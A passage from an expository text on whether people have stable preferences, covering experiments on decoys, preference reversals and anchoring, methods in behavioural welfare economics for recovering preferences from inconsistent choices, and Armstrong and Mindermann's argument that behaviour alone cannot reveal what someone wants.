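Adding an option to a menu can also change how people choose between the others. Sen's diner, who picks steak only when frog's legs are on the menu, has learned something about the kitchen from seeing them there. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described an effect that is harder to explain as learning. To a choice between two options they added a decoy that was clearly worse than one but not clearly worse than the other, and more people then chose the option that was clearly better than the decoy.

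Dan Ariely, a behavioural economist, later gave a well-known example. He offered 100 students a choice of subscriptions to *The Economist*: online only for $59, print only for $125, or both for $125. Eighty-four chose both, sixteen chose online only, and nobody chose print only. When he offered other students the same choice without the print-only subscription, just 32 out of 100 chose both. Nobody had wanted the option he removed, yet removing it apparently reversed the majority. (One could object that the print-only price told students what the magazine thought a printed copy was worth.)

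The effect may be less general than such examples suggest. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that decoys worked when people saw the options described in numbers, but rarely when they saw pictures of the options or tasted them. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also failed to produce the effect in most of their attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that nobody should expect a decoy to work on people who already strongly prefer one option, or who don't notice that the decoy is worse.

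Their reply is reasonable, but it limits what the decoy effect can show about preferences in general. If a strong prior preference protects people from decoys, then some people have preferences before they choose. The reply also needs an independent measure of the strength of those preferences, because otherwise one could explain away any failed experiment by saying that the participants must already have made up their minds.

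### Bets and prices

The biggest problem for the view that people have stable preferences is that their answers can depend on how they are asked. In the first experiment in Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), 173 male students chose between two bets in each of a series of pairs. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

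If Nadia prefers the safe bet, she should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But the students' answers across six pairs were as follows.

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 83 per cent of the time. The opposite reversal was rare. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the odds.

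Could the students have had stable preferences and simply made slips? Suppose they truly prefer the safe bet with probability *p*, and report the opposite of their preference at some fixed rate when choosing and at another fixed rate when pricing. Call the four shares in the table *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, reading along the rows. The two rates of slips then cancel out, leaving

*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*).

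The right-hand side comes to about 0.29, but *p*(1 − *p*) can't exceed 0.25, its value when *p* is a half, so no value of *p* fits. No value fits their other two experiments either, so slips of this kind can't explain the results on their own.

In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. They chose between the bets and priced them three times, while the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and encouraged them to reconsider. When they chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56 per cent of the time. The experimenter then interviewed eleven of them, pointed out the inconsistency and urged them to resolve it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only when he showed them that he could keep taking their points through repeated trades. Two refused to change anything and insisted that all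 their answers reflected how they felt.

These interviews give evidence about whether the students endorsed their answers, as well as whether the answers were consistent. Nine students disowned at least one answer, so a friend could correct that answer without imposing an outside standard. But the experimenter had pressed them to be consistent, and consistency alone doesn't determine which answer to change, just as it didn't for Nadia's circle of foods.

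In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, who were almost certainly not new to betting. For one pair of bets, 87 per cent of the people who chose the safe bet asked a higher price for the long shot.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit the result as far as economics was concerned. They listed thirteen objections and possible flaws. One was that people might behave oddly when they know the experimenters are psychologists, so economists ran the new experiments. They used real incentives, let people say they were indifferent between two bets, and controlled for the order of the tasks and the money people had already won. They also tested whether people asked high prices out of a habit of bargaining.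 To their surprise, reversals remained common even when people were paid according to their answers.

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes a later study in which he, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman worked out whether people who reversed had circular preferences or gave prices that didn't match their choices. Only a tenth of the reversals were circular. Nearly two thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone. Someone might ask $6 for it but, if offered the bet or $6, would take the $6. Reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things like a week's pass to the cinemas or dinner for two instead of money. Dollar prizes seem to have a special influence on people who have to answer in dollars.

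Slovic warns that "overpricing" means only that the price is high compared with the choice. It doesn't imply that the choice is Nadia's real preference and the price a distortion. Her choice could be distorted too, for example because seeing the bets side by side makes her give too much weight to the odds.

### Arbitrary prices, orderly answers

A person can also give consistent answers without already having a preference. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that their answers might commit them to a real purchase.

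The digits had nothing to do with the products, but students whose numbers were in the top fifth were willing to pay $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Such a starting number is called an anchor. Almost everyone still put a higher price on the keyboard than on a cordless trackball, and on the better wine than on the ordinary one, so someone who saw only one student's prices would find them sensible.

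The students may not have known much about keyboards, so in the next experiment 132 people heard an unpleasant high-pitched sound for 30 seconds before answering questions about it. Some were asked whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would require to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those first asked about 10 cents wanted 40 cents on average, and those first asked about 50 cents wanted 60. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, in about the same proportions. The gap between the groups did not shrink over nine rounds, even though people heard the sound again whenever they agreed to a price.

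Which anchor comes first also matters. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different sounds. One group answered questions about 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other answered them in the opposite order. By the third sound, both groups had seen the same three amounts, but the group that had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents and the other for 63. The order shouldn't have mattered if the amounts had only given them information. Ariely and colleagues conclude that people's first answers are partly arbitrary and that people then try to make their later answers fit.

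To explain this, they suggest that a person has a range of acceptable prices. For example, Nadia's range for a certain wine might be $5 to $30, so she will refuse it at $40 and accept it at $3. At $25, her preferences don't determine an answer, but she has to give one. If she says yes and is then asked about a better wine, she remembers accepting the ordinary one at $25 and names a higher price. Her answers now satisfy the axioms of revealed preference because she based the second on the first, even though she had no exact price in mind beforehand.

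Replications have given mixed results. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that anchors had only weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with the unpleasant sound and got a much smaller difference, which could have arisen by chance. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate average effect. Anchors probably do move prices, but they may not typically triple them.

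In one of the original experiments, with 90 students, Ariely and colleagues used social security numbers as anchors and afterwards asked the students to rank the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. The anchors changed the prices but made no detectable difference to the ranking. So the students may have had stable attitudes to the sound and been unsure only how to turn them into dollars.

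That defence doesn't work if people are also unsure whether an experience is good or bad. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by the same researchers, argues that they sometimes are. In one of its experiments, students considered attending a poetry reading. Most of those first asked whether they would pay to attend were willing to pay something, while most of those first asked whether they would attend if paid wanted payment. The first question seems to affect how people rank attending against staying away, not just the price they put on attending.

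### Construction and discovery

Slovic concludes from such research that people often construct their preferences while answering, rather than merely revealing them. He quotes a comparison with three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks preferences are often like the third umpire's pitches. Simon (2008) reports a similar comparison, in which forming a preference is more like architecture than archaeology.

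Charles Plott, who had tried with David Grether to eliminate the reversals, defended a different view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his discovered-preference hypothesis, people have coherent preferences but don't always act on them in unfamiliar situations. With practice, feedback and enough at stake, they find out what they prefer and their choices become stable. On this view, the first price someone puts on a bet is poor evidence of her preferences, just as her early typing errors on an unfamiliar keyboard are poor evidence of what she is trying to write.

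There is some evidence that experience in markets can make people's choices more consistent. According to Slovic, two teams of economists finally eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. One team, Grether and James Cox, tested the effects of incentives and repetition inside and outside markets. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) presents these experiments as a way to explain why people in markets often behave differently from people answering questions alone. Collins and James (2015) describe the result more cautiously, saying that reversals became less common. Markets don't always have this effect, since people kept reversing in an earlier experiment that let them trade the bets.

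The hypothesis plausibly explains the overpriced long shot. If Nadia asks $6 for a bet she would sell for $4, she will miss sales she would have welcomed. After a few rounds, she will probably ask for less, having learned to name a price that fits a preference she already had.

But reversals would also disappear if people merely learned to be consistent. The market takes money from people whose answers conflict, whichever answer is at fault. Nadia can stop losing money by changing either her prices or her choices so that the two agree. A student with no prior preference between the bets could avoid these losses by picking one ranking and sticking to it.

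A better test is whether people who start with different valuations end up with the same ones. Ariely and colleagues had 53 students bid in small groups for the chance to be paid to listen to the unpleasant sound. Some groups had an anchor of 10 cents and others an anchor of a dollar. Over nine rounds, bids became more alike within each group, but the low-anchor bids and the high-anchor bids did not converge. For the 60-second sound, the average bid was 67 cents with the low anchor and $2.11 with the high one. Bidders apparently learned what the others in the room were asking, and the others had seen the same anchor.

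This counts against the idea that practice in a market is enough to reveal a single price. It less clearly refutes Plott's hypothesis, because the experiment lasted about 25 minutes and didn't let participants learn what else the money would buy. Someone who sold her time this way every week might find out that an extra dollar wasn't worth a headache. If the high and low groups had traded with each other, their bids might also have converged, but imitation could have been the reason.

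Another drawback of using practice to discover what people like is that practice can change it, as it apparently did for the infants who came to enjoy a vegetable purée. If Nadia dislikes her first olive and loves her twentieth, she may have discovered a liking or acquired one. Anyone who claims that she preferred olives all along needs evidence about her earlier attitude, which her later choices alone can't supply.

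Plott conceded in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that direct tests can refute the theory of rational behaviour, and that economists keep it because no alternative achieves as much. This is a good reason to use the theory to predict prices in a busy market, but a weaker reason to believe that each trader arrived with the preferences the theory attributes to her.

Neither view has to hold for every choice. The existence of true preferences is in doubt where choosing creates a preference and there was no earlier attitude for a correction to recover. If Nadia has never thought about what she would charge to sit through a loud noise, there may be no price she really wanted before someone asked. Answering may give her a definite preference, but a different first question would have given her a different one. But not everything she wants is created this way. She already preferred a keyboard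 to a trackball before any experimenter asked, and no first question is likely to make her prefer spoiled soup to fresh.

The discovery hypothesis supports the existence of a prior preference mainly for choices that people can repeat and learn from. Nadia has eaten crisps and soup hundreds of times and knows how she feels after each, so she could plausibly find out which she prefers on an ordinary evening. She can't practise choosing a career or having a first child, because she gets few attempts and each one changes her life. She can't practise choosing between the pyramids and the giant panda at all. For these choices, the hypothesis gives no reason to think that she already has a settled preference, though the experiments on sounds and bets don't show that she lacks one.

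## Recovering one preference from inconsistent choices

Economists who advise on pensions or school meals often have to make recommendations using only a record of conflicting choices, before anyone knows whether people discover their preferences or construct them. Many assume that each person has one true preference and that context pushes her choices away from it. An economist who knows how context affects her choices can then correct for it and work out her true preference. This is the usual approach in behavioural welfare economics, which studies what is good for people who choose inconsistently.

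### Context as error

Some choices are plainly mistakes. In some energy markets, competing companies sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often miss the cheapest because the tariffs are complicated. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept that these customers have a true preference for paying less. They contrast this with a 1990 experiment in which Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for, and let others choose between a mug and various sums of money. The sellers' median price was $7.12, but the choosers valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could go home with a mug or with the same sums of money, and having owned a mug for a few minutes hardly seems a good reason to value it more than twice as much. The size of the bill shows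 which energy customers made a mistake, whatever their attitudes, but there is no similar way to tell whether $7.12 is too high for the mug or $3.12 too low.

Hausman calls the usual remedy preference purification. An economist treats some of the conflicting choices as mistakes and reconstructs what the person would have preferred without them. The best-known test for a mistake comes from *Nudge* (2008), by Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. By this test, a decision is a mistake if the person would have decided differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The book imagines a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is displayed prominently. The director has to put something at the front, so Thaler and Sunstein advise her to choose the arrangement that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves".

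Calculation can also purify preferences. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about gambles between states of health, but the answers conflict. The doctor can use them to estimate how far the patient's weighting of outcomes departs from their actual probabilities, and how much extra weight the patient gives to losses. She then removes both distortions and chooses the treatment using the preferences that remain.

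In both the cafeteria and the hospital, the method assumes that the preferences left after correcting for mistakes don't depend on context. If customers with perfect attention and self-control still chose food based on its position, the director would still have no single preference to guide her. Infante and colleagues object that Thaler and Sunstein assume this won't happen and never defend the assumption.

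### Choices that never conflict

Economists can do without the assumption if they use only the choices that agree. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe every choice by a menu *X* and an ancillary condition *d*. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may change what someone picks but that an adviser doesn't regard as relevant to her welfare, such as the order in which a form lists the options. Write *C*(*X*, *d*) for the options she is willing to choose from *X* under *d*, and *G* for the set of choice situations that the adviser admits as relevant to welfare. Then *x* is unambiguously chosen over *y*, written *x* P\* *y*, if

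for every (*X*, *d*) in *G* with both *x* and *y* in *X*, *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*).

In other words, she never chooses *y* when she could have had *x*, in any situation that counts.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest deciding which features are ancillary by asking what would change if someone else made the choice for Nadia. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. When Nadia chooses is a fact about her choosing, so it is ancillary. Hunger can be part of the option or ancillary. If Nadia will be hungry when she eats the crisps, her hunger changes what eating them is like, so it is part of the option. But if she is hungry on Monday while ordering food for Friday, her hunger is only a condition of choosing and therefore ancillary, as it was for some of the office workers in Amsterdam.

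Suppose Nadia orders a snack that will arrive just after lunch on Friday. When she orders hungry, she ranks crisps first, then an apple, then bread. When she orders after a meal, she ranks the apple first, then crisps, then bread. She never takes bread when crisps or an apple are available, so both rank above bread. But her choice between crisps and the apple depends on whether she is hungry when she orders, so neither ranks above the other. An adviser who has to order for her knows not to send bread, but not whether to send crisps or the apple.

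In a third state, Nadia orders in a hurry and takes whatever the form lists first. The form lists bread, then the apple, then crisps. If the adviser counts these orders too, Nadia has at some point chosen each food over each of the others, so the adviser can no longer rank any food above another.

Since each state here gives a full ranking and can occur with any menu, P\* ranks one option above another exactly when Nadia prefers it in every state, whether she is hungry, sated or hurried. Unlike majority rule across states, this method doesn't depend on whether someone counts hunger once or divides it into mild, moderate and severe hunger that all produce the same ranking. But a single state with the opposite preference is enough to leave two options unranked. This matters little if context shifts choices only slightly. For example, if different anchors moved Nadia's price for a bottle of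 wine between $14 and $15, only offers in that range would be in doubt.

P\* also works when Nadia's choices form a circle, in which she takes crisps over bread, bread over soup, and soup over crisps. If P\* ranked them in a circle too, each would rank below another, and she could take none of them when offered all three. But she does take one. If she takes crisps, then P\* ranks crisps above bread and bread above soup, but leaves crisps and soup unranked because she has chosen each over the other. P\* isn't transitive here, but it never forms a circle as long as the adviser admits the choice from the full menu.

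Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no rule can rank more than P\* without overruling some choice. If P\* doesn't put *x* above *y*, Nadia has chosen *y* at least once when *x* was available, so a rule that puts *x* above *y* implies that she should have chosen differently that time.

Respecting every choice can mean approving of an option that a person would never pick from the menu in front of them. In one example, loosely based on an experiment, a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. P\* doesn't rule out either option as best for him when there are thirty flavours. Buying nothing might be best because that is what he does, but strawberry might be best because he takes it over each alternative when the choice is less overwhelming.

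### Leaving situations out

The verdict on Nadia's snack depends entirely on which of her orders the adviser admits:

| Orders admitted | What Nadia unambiguously chooses |
|---|---|
| hungry, sated and hurried | nothing over anything |
| hungry and sated | crisps over bread, apple over bread |
| sated and hurried | apple over crisps |
| hungry and hurried | nothing over anything |
| hungry only | crisps over apple over bread |
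| sated only | apple over crisps over bread |
| hurried only | bread over apple over crisps |

Excluding a state can add a comparison but never remove one. An adviser who excludes enough states will always get a complete ranking, and can put any of the three foods at the top by choosing which state to keep. So the reasons for excluding a state matter more than the definition of P\*.

The main reason Bernheim and Rangel accept for discarding a choice is that the person misunderstood her options. She may have looked at only a few of them, forgotten a relevant fact, or wrongly predicted what an option would lead to. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that they want to be hit. In another example, a man chooses one thing when he hears his options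 described and another when part of the description is in writing. If an eye doctor certifies that he is blind, we should go by the first choice. Evidence from outside economics, including brain scans, may show which choices to discard, but the ranking must still be based on the remaining choices.

The adviser could discard Nadia's hurried orders on these grounds if it turned out that she had no idea what was further down the form. The case for discarding her hungry orders is less clear. If she orders crisps because she wrongly expects to be as hungry on Friday as she is on Monday, the adviser could keep only the sated orders and send an apple. (Had the snack been due late in the afternoon, the sated orders might have been the ones based on a false prediction.) But if she predicts Friday's hunger correctly whenever someone asks, and still orders crisps when she is hungry on Monday, she has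 misunderstood nothing, and the adviser has no grounds for choosing between her hungry and sated orders.

Addiction is also a hard case for the criterion. Bernheim and Rangel would discard what an addict chooses around cues she associates with the drug, because repeated use causes a brain system that forecasts rewards to malfunction in response to those cues. Yet if the theory of incentive sensitisation is right, someone can crave a drug while knowing that she won't enjoy it, so it is odd to say that she has misunderstood her options. Bernheim and Rangel also mention impairments that stop people from carrying out the course of action they desire, which describes her better. But to discard her choice for that reason, the adviser must already know which course she desires.

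They consider several other criteria and find problems with each. One is to keep the choices that are consistent with each other and drop the rest, but any single choice is consistent with itself, so somebody has to decide how large a pattern must be. Another is to trust choices between two options, which people may understand better, but these can form a circle, as Nadia's did before she faced all three foods at once. A third is to follow what she usually does and ignore the exceptions. Suppose she orders fruit on every day before Friday but takes chocolate when Friday comes. Fruit is her usual choice if we count the days on which she could order, but chocolate is her usual choice if we count purchases and she buys most of her snacks on the spot. Ignoring the exceptions may also discard the choices she makes when she is thinking best.

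Asking Nadia which of her choices should count doesn't settle the matter by itself because, as Bernheim and Rangel argue, her answer would be one more choice. Adding it to the record can't make P\* rank more pairs of options, and may make it rank fewer. Her answer helps only if the adviser also discards the choice she rejects, and nothing in her choices shows that a choice about choices should override the others. Her answer also isn't always neutral. When Monday's order conflicts with what she takes on Friday, she has to decide which should count before Friday's choice and at a distance from the food, just as she does when she orders on Monday.

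This shows that choices alone can't establish the authority of a meta-preference. That is less of a problem if someone already has a reason, such as respect for endorsement, to give meta-preferences that authority. For instance, an adviser who defers to what the drinker wants while on semaglutide adds a principle to P\*, but the drinker accepts that principle both on and off the drug.

### People whom the frame doesn't move

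To apply P\*, an adviser needs to know what the same person does in several situations, but governments and companies usually see each person choose once. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how much they can still learn if different people face different frames, meaning features of a choice that should not affect what anyone prefers.

Their example is a company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. Under one policy, it may do so only if a customer gives permission, and 40 per cent do. Under the other, it may do so unless a customer objects, and 65 per cent let it. Suppose the company assigns customers to the two policies at random, and that a default can attract people but never repel them. Then the 40 per cent who gave permission when they had to ask for it would also have allowed it under the other policy. Likewise, the 35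 per cent who objected would never have volunteered. So 75 per cent of customers would choose the same way under either policy, and the share of them who favour sharing their data is

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) ≈ 53 per cent.

One can therefore learn what these consistent customers want as a group without knowing who most of them are. If some customers always reject the default, they push the estimate towards a half, so the true share among consistent customers would be at least 53 per cent.

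The calculation also assumes that people who choose the same way under both frames choose what they prefer. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that this assumption can be false. Someone who is always too impatient to save will refuse a pension however the form is worded, and the method will count the impatience as a preference.

The remaining 25 per cent of customers go along with the default. If a share *q* of them favours sharing, then 0.40 + 0.25*q* of all customers do. If *q* is unknown, that total could be anywhere from 40 to 65 per cent, and most customers favour sharing only if *q* is above 0.4. The simplest assumption is that people's preferences are unrelated to whether the default affects their choice, which implies that 53 per cent of all customers favour sharing.

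That assumption is often doubtful, because people who care strongly about a question are more likely to override a default. If opponents of sharing care more than supporters, the consistent group will contain too many opponents. Goldin and Reck therefore suggest comparing people with similar characteristics, such as education, or changing how easily the frame sways people without changing what they want, for instance by putting some under time pressure. In data on workplace pensions, they found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they preferred to enrol, so the preferences of consistent employees were a poor guide to those of other employees.

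Extrapolating from the 75 per cent to the 25 per cent also requires the philosophical assumption that the second group has preferences about sharing data but fails to act on them. Goldin and Reck note that someone who thinks these customers have no preferences worth counting should stop at the figure for the consistent group. If Nadia follows the default, a statistic about other customers gives a reasonable guess about what she prefers only if she has a preference about sharing data.

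### The perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues doubt that people always have a consistent preference to recover. They argue that purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent who knows what it wants, inside a psychological shell that distracts it, misinforms it and causes errors in its decisions. No economist believes that people are literally built like this, but purification can succeed only if people can form preferences that don't vary with context. Infante and colleagues object that nobody has described the reasoning that would produce such preferences. Psychologists can already explain why customers take the food at the front, since people give more weight to what they notice, and labelling one distribution of attention as correct adds nothing to that explanation.

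Their main argument is a thought experiment. Joe takes the cream cake when it is at the front of the counter and the fruit when that is at the front. SuperReasoner has the same tastes and feelings as Joe, but he also has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and he knows every published fact. Would SuperReasoner still choose by position?

He knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts determined which was better for him, he would work out the answer and act on it, wherever the food was placed. But they may not determine how much pleasure is worth how much health. He would then have no overall reason to choose one over the other, but would still feel Joe's inclination towards whatever is in front. Infante and colleagues can think of no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by following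 that inclination. He could follow it without claiming that cake is more valuable at the front of a counter, because he would only be using it to pick when his reasons don't settle the choice.

A critic could insist that a rational agent must be able to rank everything. SuperReasoner would then have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit and stick to it, and it is hard to see in what sense ordinary Joe had that ranking all along.

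People sometimes correct themselves as purification requires. The statistician Leonard Savage considered a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. The first is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000. Savage took the certain money in the first and the bigger prize in the second, as many people do, which broke the axioms of his own theory. He then imagined each choice as a lottery with a hundred tickets. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option he takes, so only the first eleven matter. In both choices, those eleven tickets offer either $500,000 for certain or ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He found that he preferred the certain money,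 changed his second answer, and felt that he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues point out that he resolved a conflict between two inclinations by consulting a third, which he happened to trust more. They don't say he was wrong to do this, but someone who trusted a different inclination could have changed the first answer instead and been just as consistent. So even a sincere correction by the person himself doesn't show that there was only one correction to make.

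The thought experiment applies only if Joe's reasons don't settle the matter. If he avoids the fruit because he wrongly thinks it is rotten, SuperReasoner takes it wherever it is on the counter, and purification works. Infante and colleagues show that context can still affect a choice after every error of reasoning has been removed, so an economist can't conclude that Joe has made a mistake just because context influenced his choice.

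### What defenders of correction can say

Hausman, whom Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden count as a partial ally of purification, replied that one can say what Joe prefers without putting a second agent inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then health and appearance evidently matter more to him than sweets. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden fill in the story differently. Their Joe values health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he might equally regret having to eat the fruit if he got to the cafeteria with too little money for cake. One could ask him which setting best represents his true self, but his answer may depend on where he is asked.

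Hausman also suggested running experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that people sometimes choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, and neither way of asking looks biased.

The point about bets is convincing, but the point about regret assumes that Joe's regrets are evenly balanced, and real people's may not be. Somebody could ask Joe whether he regrets his choice when he is at home, at work, in front of a mirror, and in the cafeteria an hour after lunch. If he regretted the cake almost everywhere and the fruit almost nowhere, Hausman would have good evidence that health matters more to Joe. If Joe's answers were split, asking him again would not show which matters more.

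Hausman later criticised Thaler and Sunstein more openly. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), he argues that their standard is inconsistent with behavioural economists' own finding that people lack a stable ranking of their options. He adds that anyone who calls a choice flawed needs some standard of correctness. The claim that fruit is better for Joe would provide one, but it would concern his welfare and leave open what he prefers.

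Bernheim offers a different defence, saying that he and Rangel define welfare directly in terms of choice, not well-being or underlying objectives. If Joe chooses by position, they leave cake and fruit unranked and attribute no hidden preference to him. Infante and colleagues still regard the framework as similar to purification, because it discards choices that people make when their reasoning is impaired. The comparison seems unfair for some exclusions. An eye doctor who knows nothing about a man's taste in food can still establish that he couldn't read the menu. The comparison is fairer when the supposed impairment is weak self-control, because saying that a craving kept Joe from what he wanted requires a view about what he wanted.

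Leaving options unranked doesn't help the cafeteria director, who must still put something at the front. Sunstein concludes that such cases require asking directly about people's welfare. Sugden objects that if Joe's judgement about what makes him better off varies with context, it can't be used to decide the context in which he should choose.

Infante and colleagues do allow a more modest use for corrected preferences. An economist who studies unemployment may need to assign every worker one home address, although some have two homes and some have none. Her classification can be useful even though some of these workers have no single true address. Similarly, the doctor with the unconscious patient could build a consistent ranking from the conflicting answers because she needs one to make a decision, without believing that it was in the patient's mind. Another doctor might build a different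 ranking without either of them being wrong.

### Opportunity instead of preference

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, would rather not build such rankings. In 2004 he proposed an opportunity criterion, which values what people are able to choose rather than how well the result satisfies their preferences. If one menu contains everything on another and something more, it offers Nadia more opportunity, whatever she picks and whether or not her picks are consistent.

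Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage* (2018) develops the idea. Collins explains in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants economists to replace utilitarianism with contractarianism as their moral basis. Economists would then advise citizens looking for terms that each can accept, rather than a benevolent planner who wants to do them good. Citizens may know that their choices vary with context and still want officials to respect those choices. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden maintains that this approach puts opportunity before welfare and before components of welfare such as health.

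The criterion avoids the problem of the mugs because nobody has to decide which price was right. But it is less useful to someone who must choose for another person. The cafeteria's customers have the same opportunities whether the cake or the fruit is at the front, so the criterion doesn't settle which to put there. And when Nadia is too ill to order for herself, her relative has to choose a meal for her and can't just offer her more options.

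Addiction is a harder problem, because an addict may want fewer options. Suppose a shop near Nadia's flat starts selling the drug. She can now buy the drug as well as everything she could buy before, so her opportunities have grown. If she is like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, she would pay to have the shop closed, while a willing addict next door would welcome the new option. The criterion treats the two alike, since the same things are for sale to both.

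Sugden's defenders could say that Nadia should also have the opportunity to bind herself, perhaps by signing an agreement on Monday that the shop must refuse to serve her. Not everyone would sign, as the offer to the grocery customers showed. But if Nadia does sign, she removes an option that she will badly want on Friday. Letting her cancel the agreement on Friday would restore that option and the danger she signed to escape. Enforcing the agreement requires a reason why Monday's opportunity to sign it matters more than Friday's opportunity to buy the drug, and we can't get that reason by comparing the sizes of the two menus.

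## Whether behaviour can settle what a person wants

An agreement that binds Nadia on Friday would be easier to justify if somebody could show that she wants to stay off the drug even while she craves it. Economists look for such preferences in an incomplete record of choices, but even a complete record wouldn't reveal them on its own. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that an observer who knew what Nadia would do and say in every possible situation, including those she will never be in, still couldn't work out what she wants without making assumptions that her behaviour doesn't support.

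### One record, many goals

What people do depends on what they want and how they pursue it. A man who loses at chess to his daughter may be a weak player who wants to win, or a strong player who wants her to enjoy the game. Armstrong and Mindermann represent a goal by a reward function *R*, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner *p*, which includes all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and weakness of will, turns the goal into behaviour. The person's policy π lists what they do in every situation. A goal and a planner fit the person's behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

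Their first theorem is that for every goal, some planner fits the behaviour π. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the goal is. So Nadia's behaviour rules out no goal, however absurd, unless someone restricts which planners are allowed.

Suppose she eats crisps every evening but, whenever a friend asks, says she wants to stop. Here are five explanations:

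| What Nadia wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| to eat the crisps and to say she wants to stop, each for its own sake | perfectly |
| to do anything except these two things | as badly as possible, so she always does what she least wants |
| nothing | she would act this way whatever she wanted |
| to stop eating crisps | sensibly, but with little self-control in the evening |
| to eat crisps without disappointing her friend | sensibly, with a white lie when the friend asks |

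The friend would consider only the last two. These may well make different predictions, for instance about what Nadia writes in a private diary, so the friend might find out that one is wrong. But the perfectly rational, perfectly anti-rational and indifferent explanations can be made to fit anything she does. In the rational one, an action scores 1 if it is what Nadia does in that situation and 0 if it isn't, and she always picks the highest score. In the anti-rational one, each 1 becomes −1 and she always picks the lowest score. In the indifferent one, everything scores 0 and the planner is the one that ignores scores. Nothing Nadia does could distinguish between these explanations, whereas in the example from Afriat's theorem, another purchase could distinguish between two rankings that both fitted.

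A relative who knows nothing about Nadia's planner therefore learns nothing from the record about what to feed her. Suppose her goal gives crisps 1 and soup −1, or the reverse. If the relative always serves crisps and she wanted soup, he falls short of the best meal by 2, the maximum possible. If he tosses a coin, he falls short by 1 on average, whichever she wanted. According to an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply here, he cannot guarantee a better result than the coin toss, because any strategy falls short by at least half the maximum shortfall for some goal.

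### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists usually reject silly hypotheses by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. They find that, by this measure, the three silly explanations are among the simplest that fit the behaviour.

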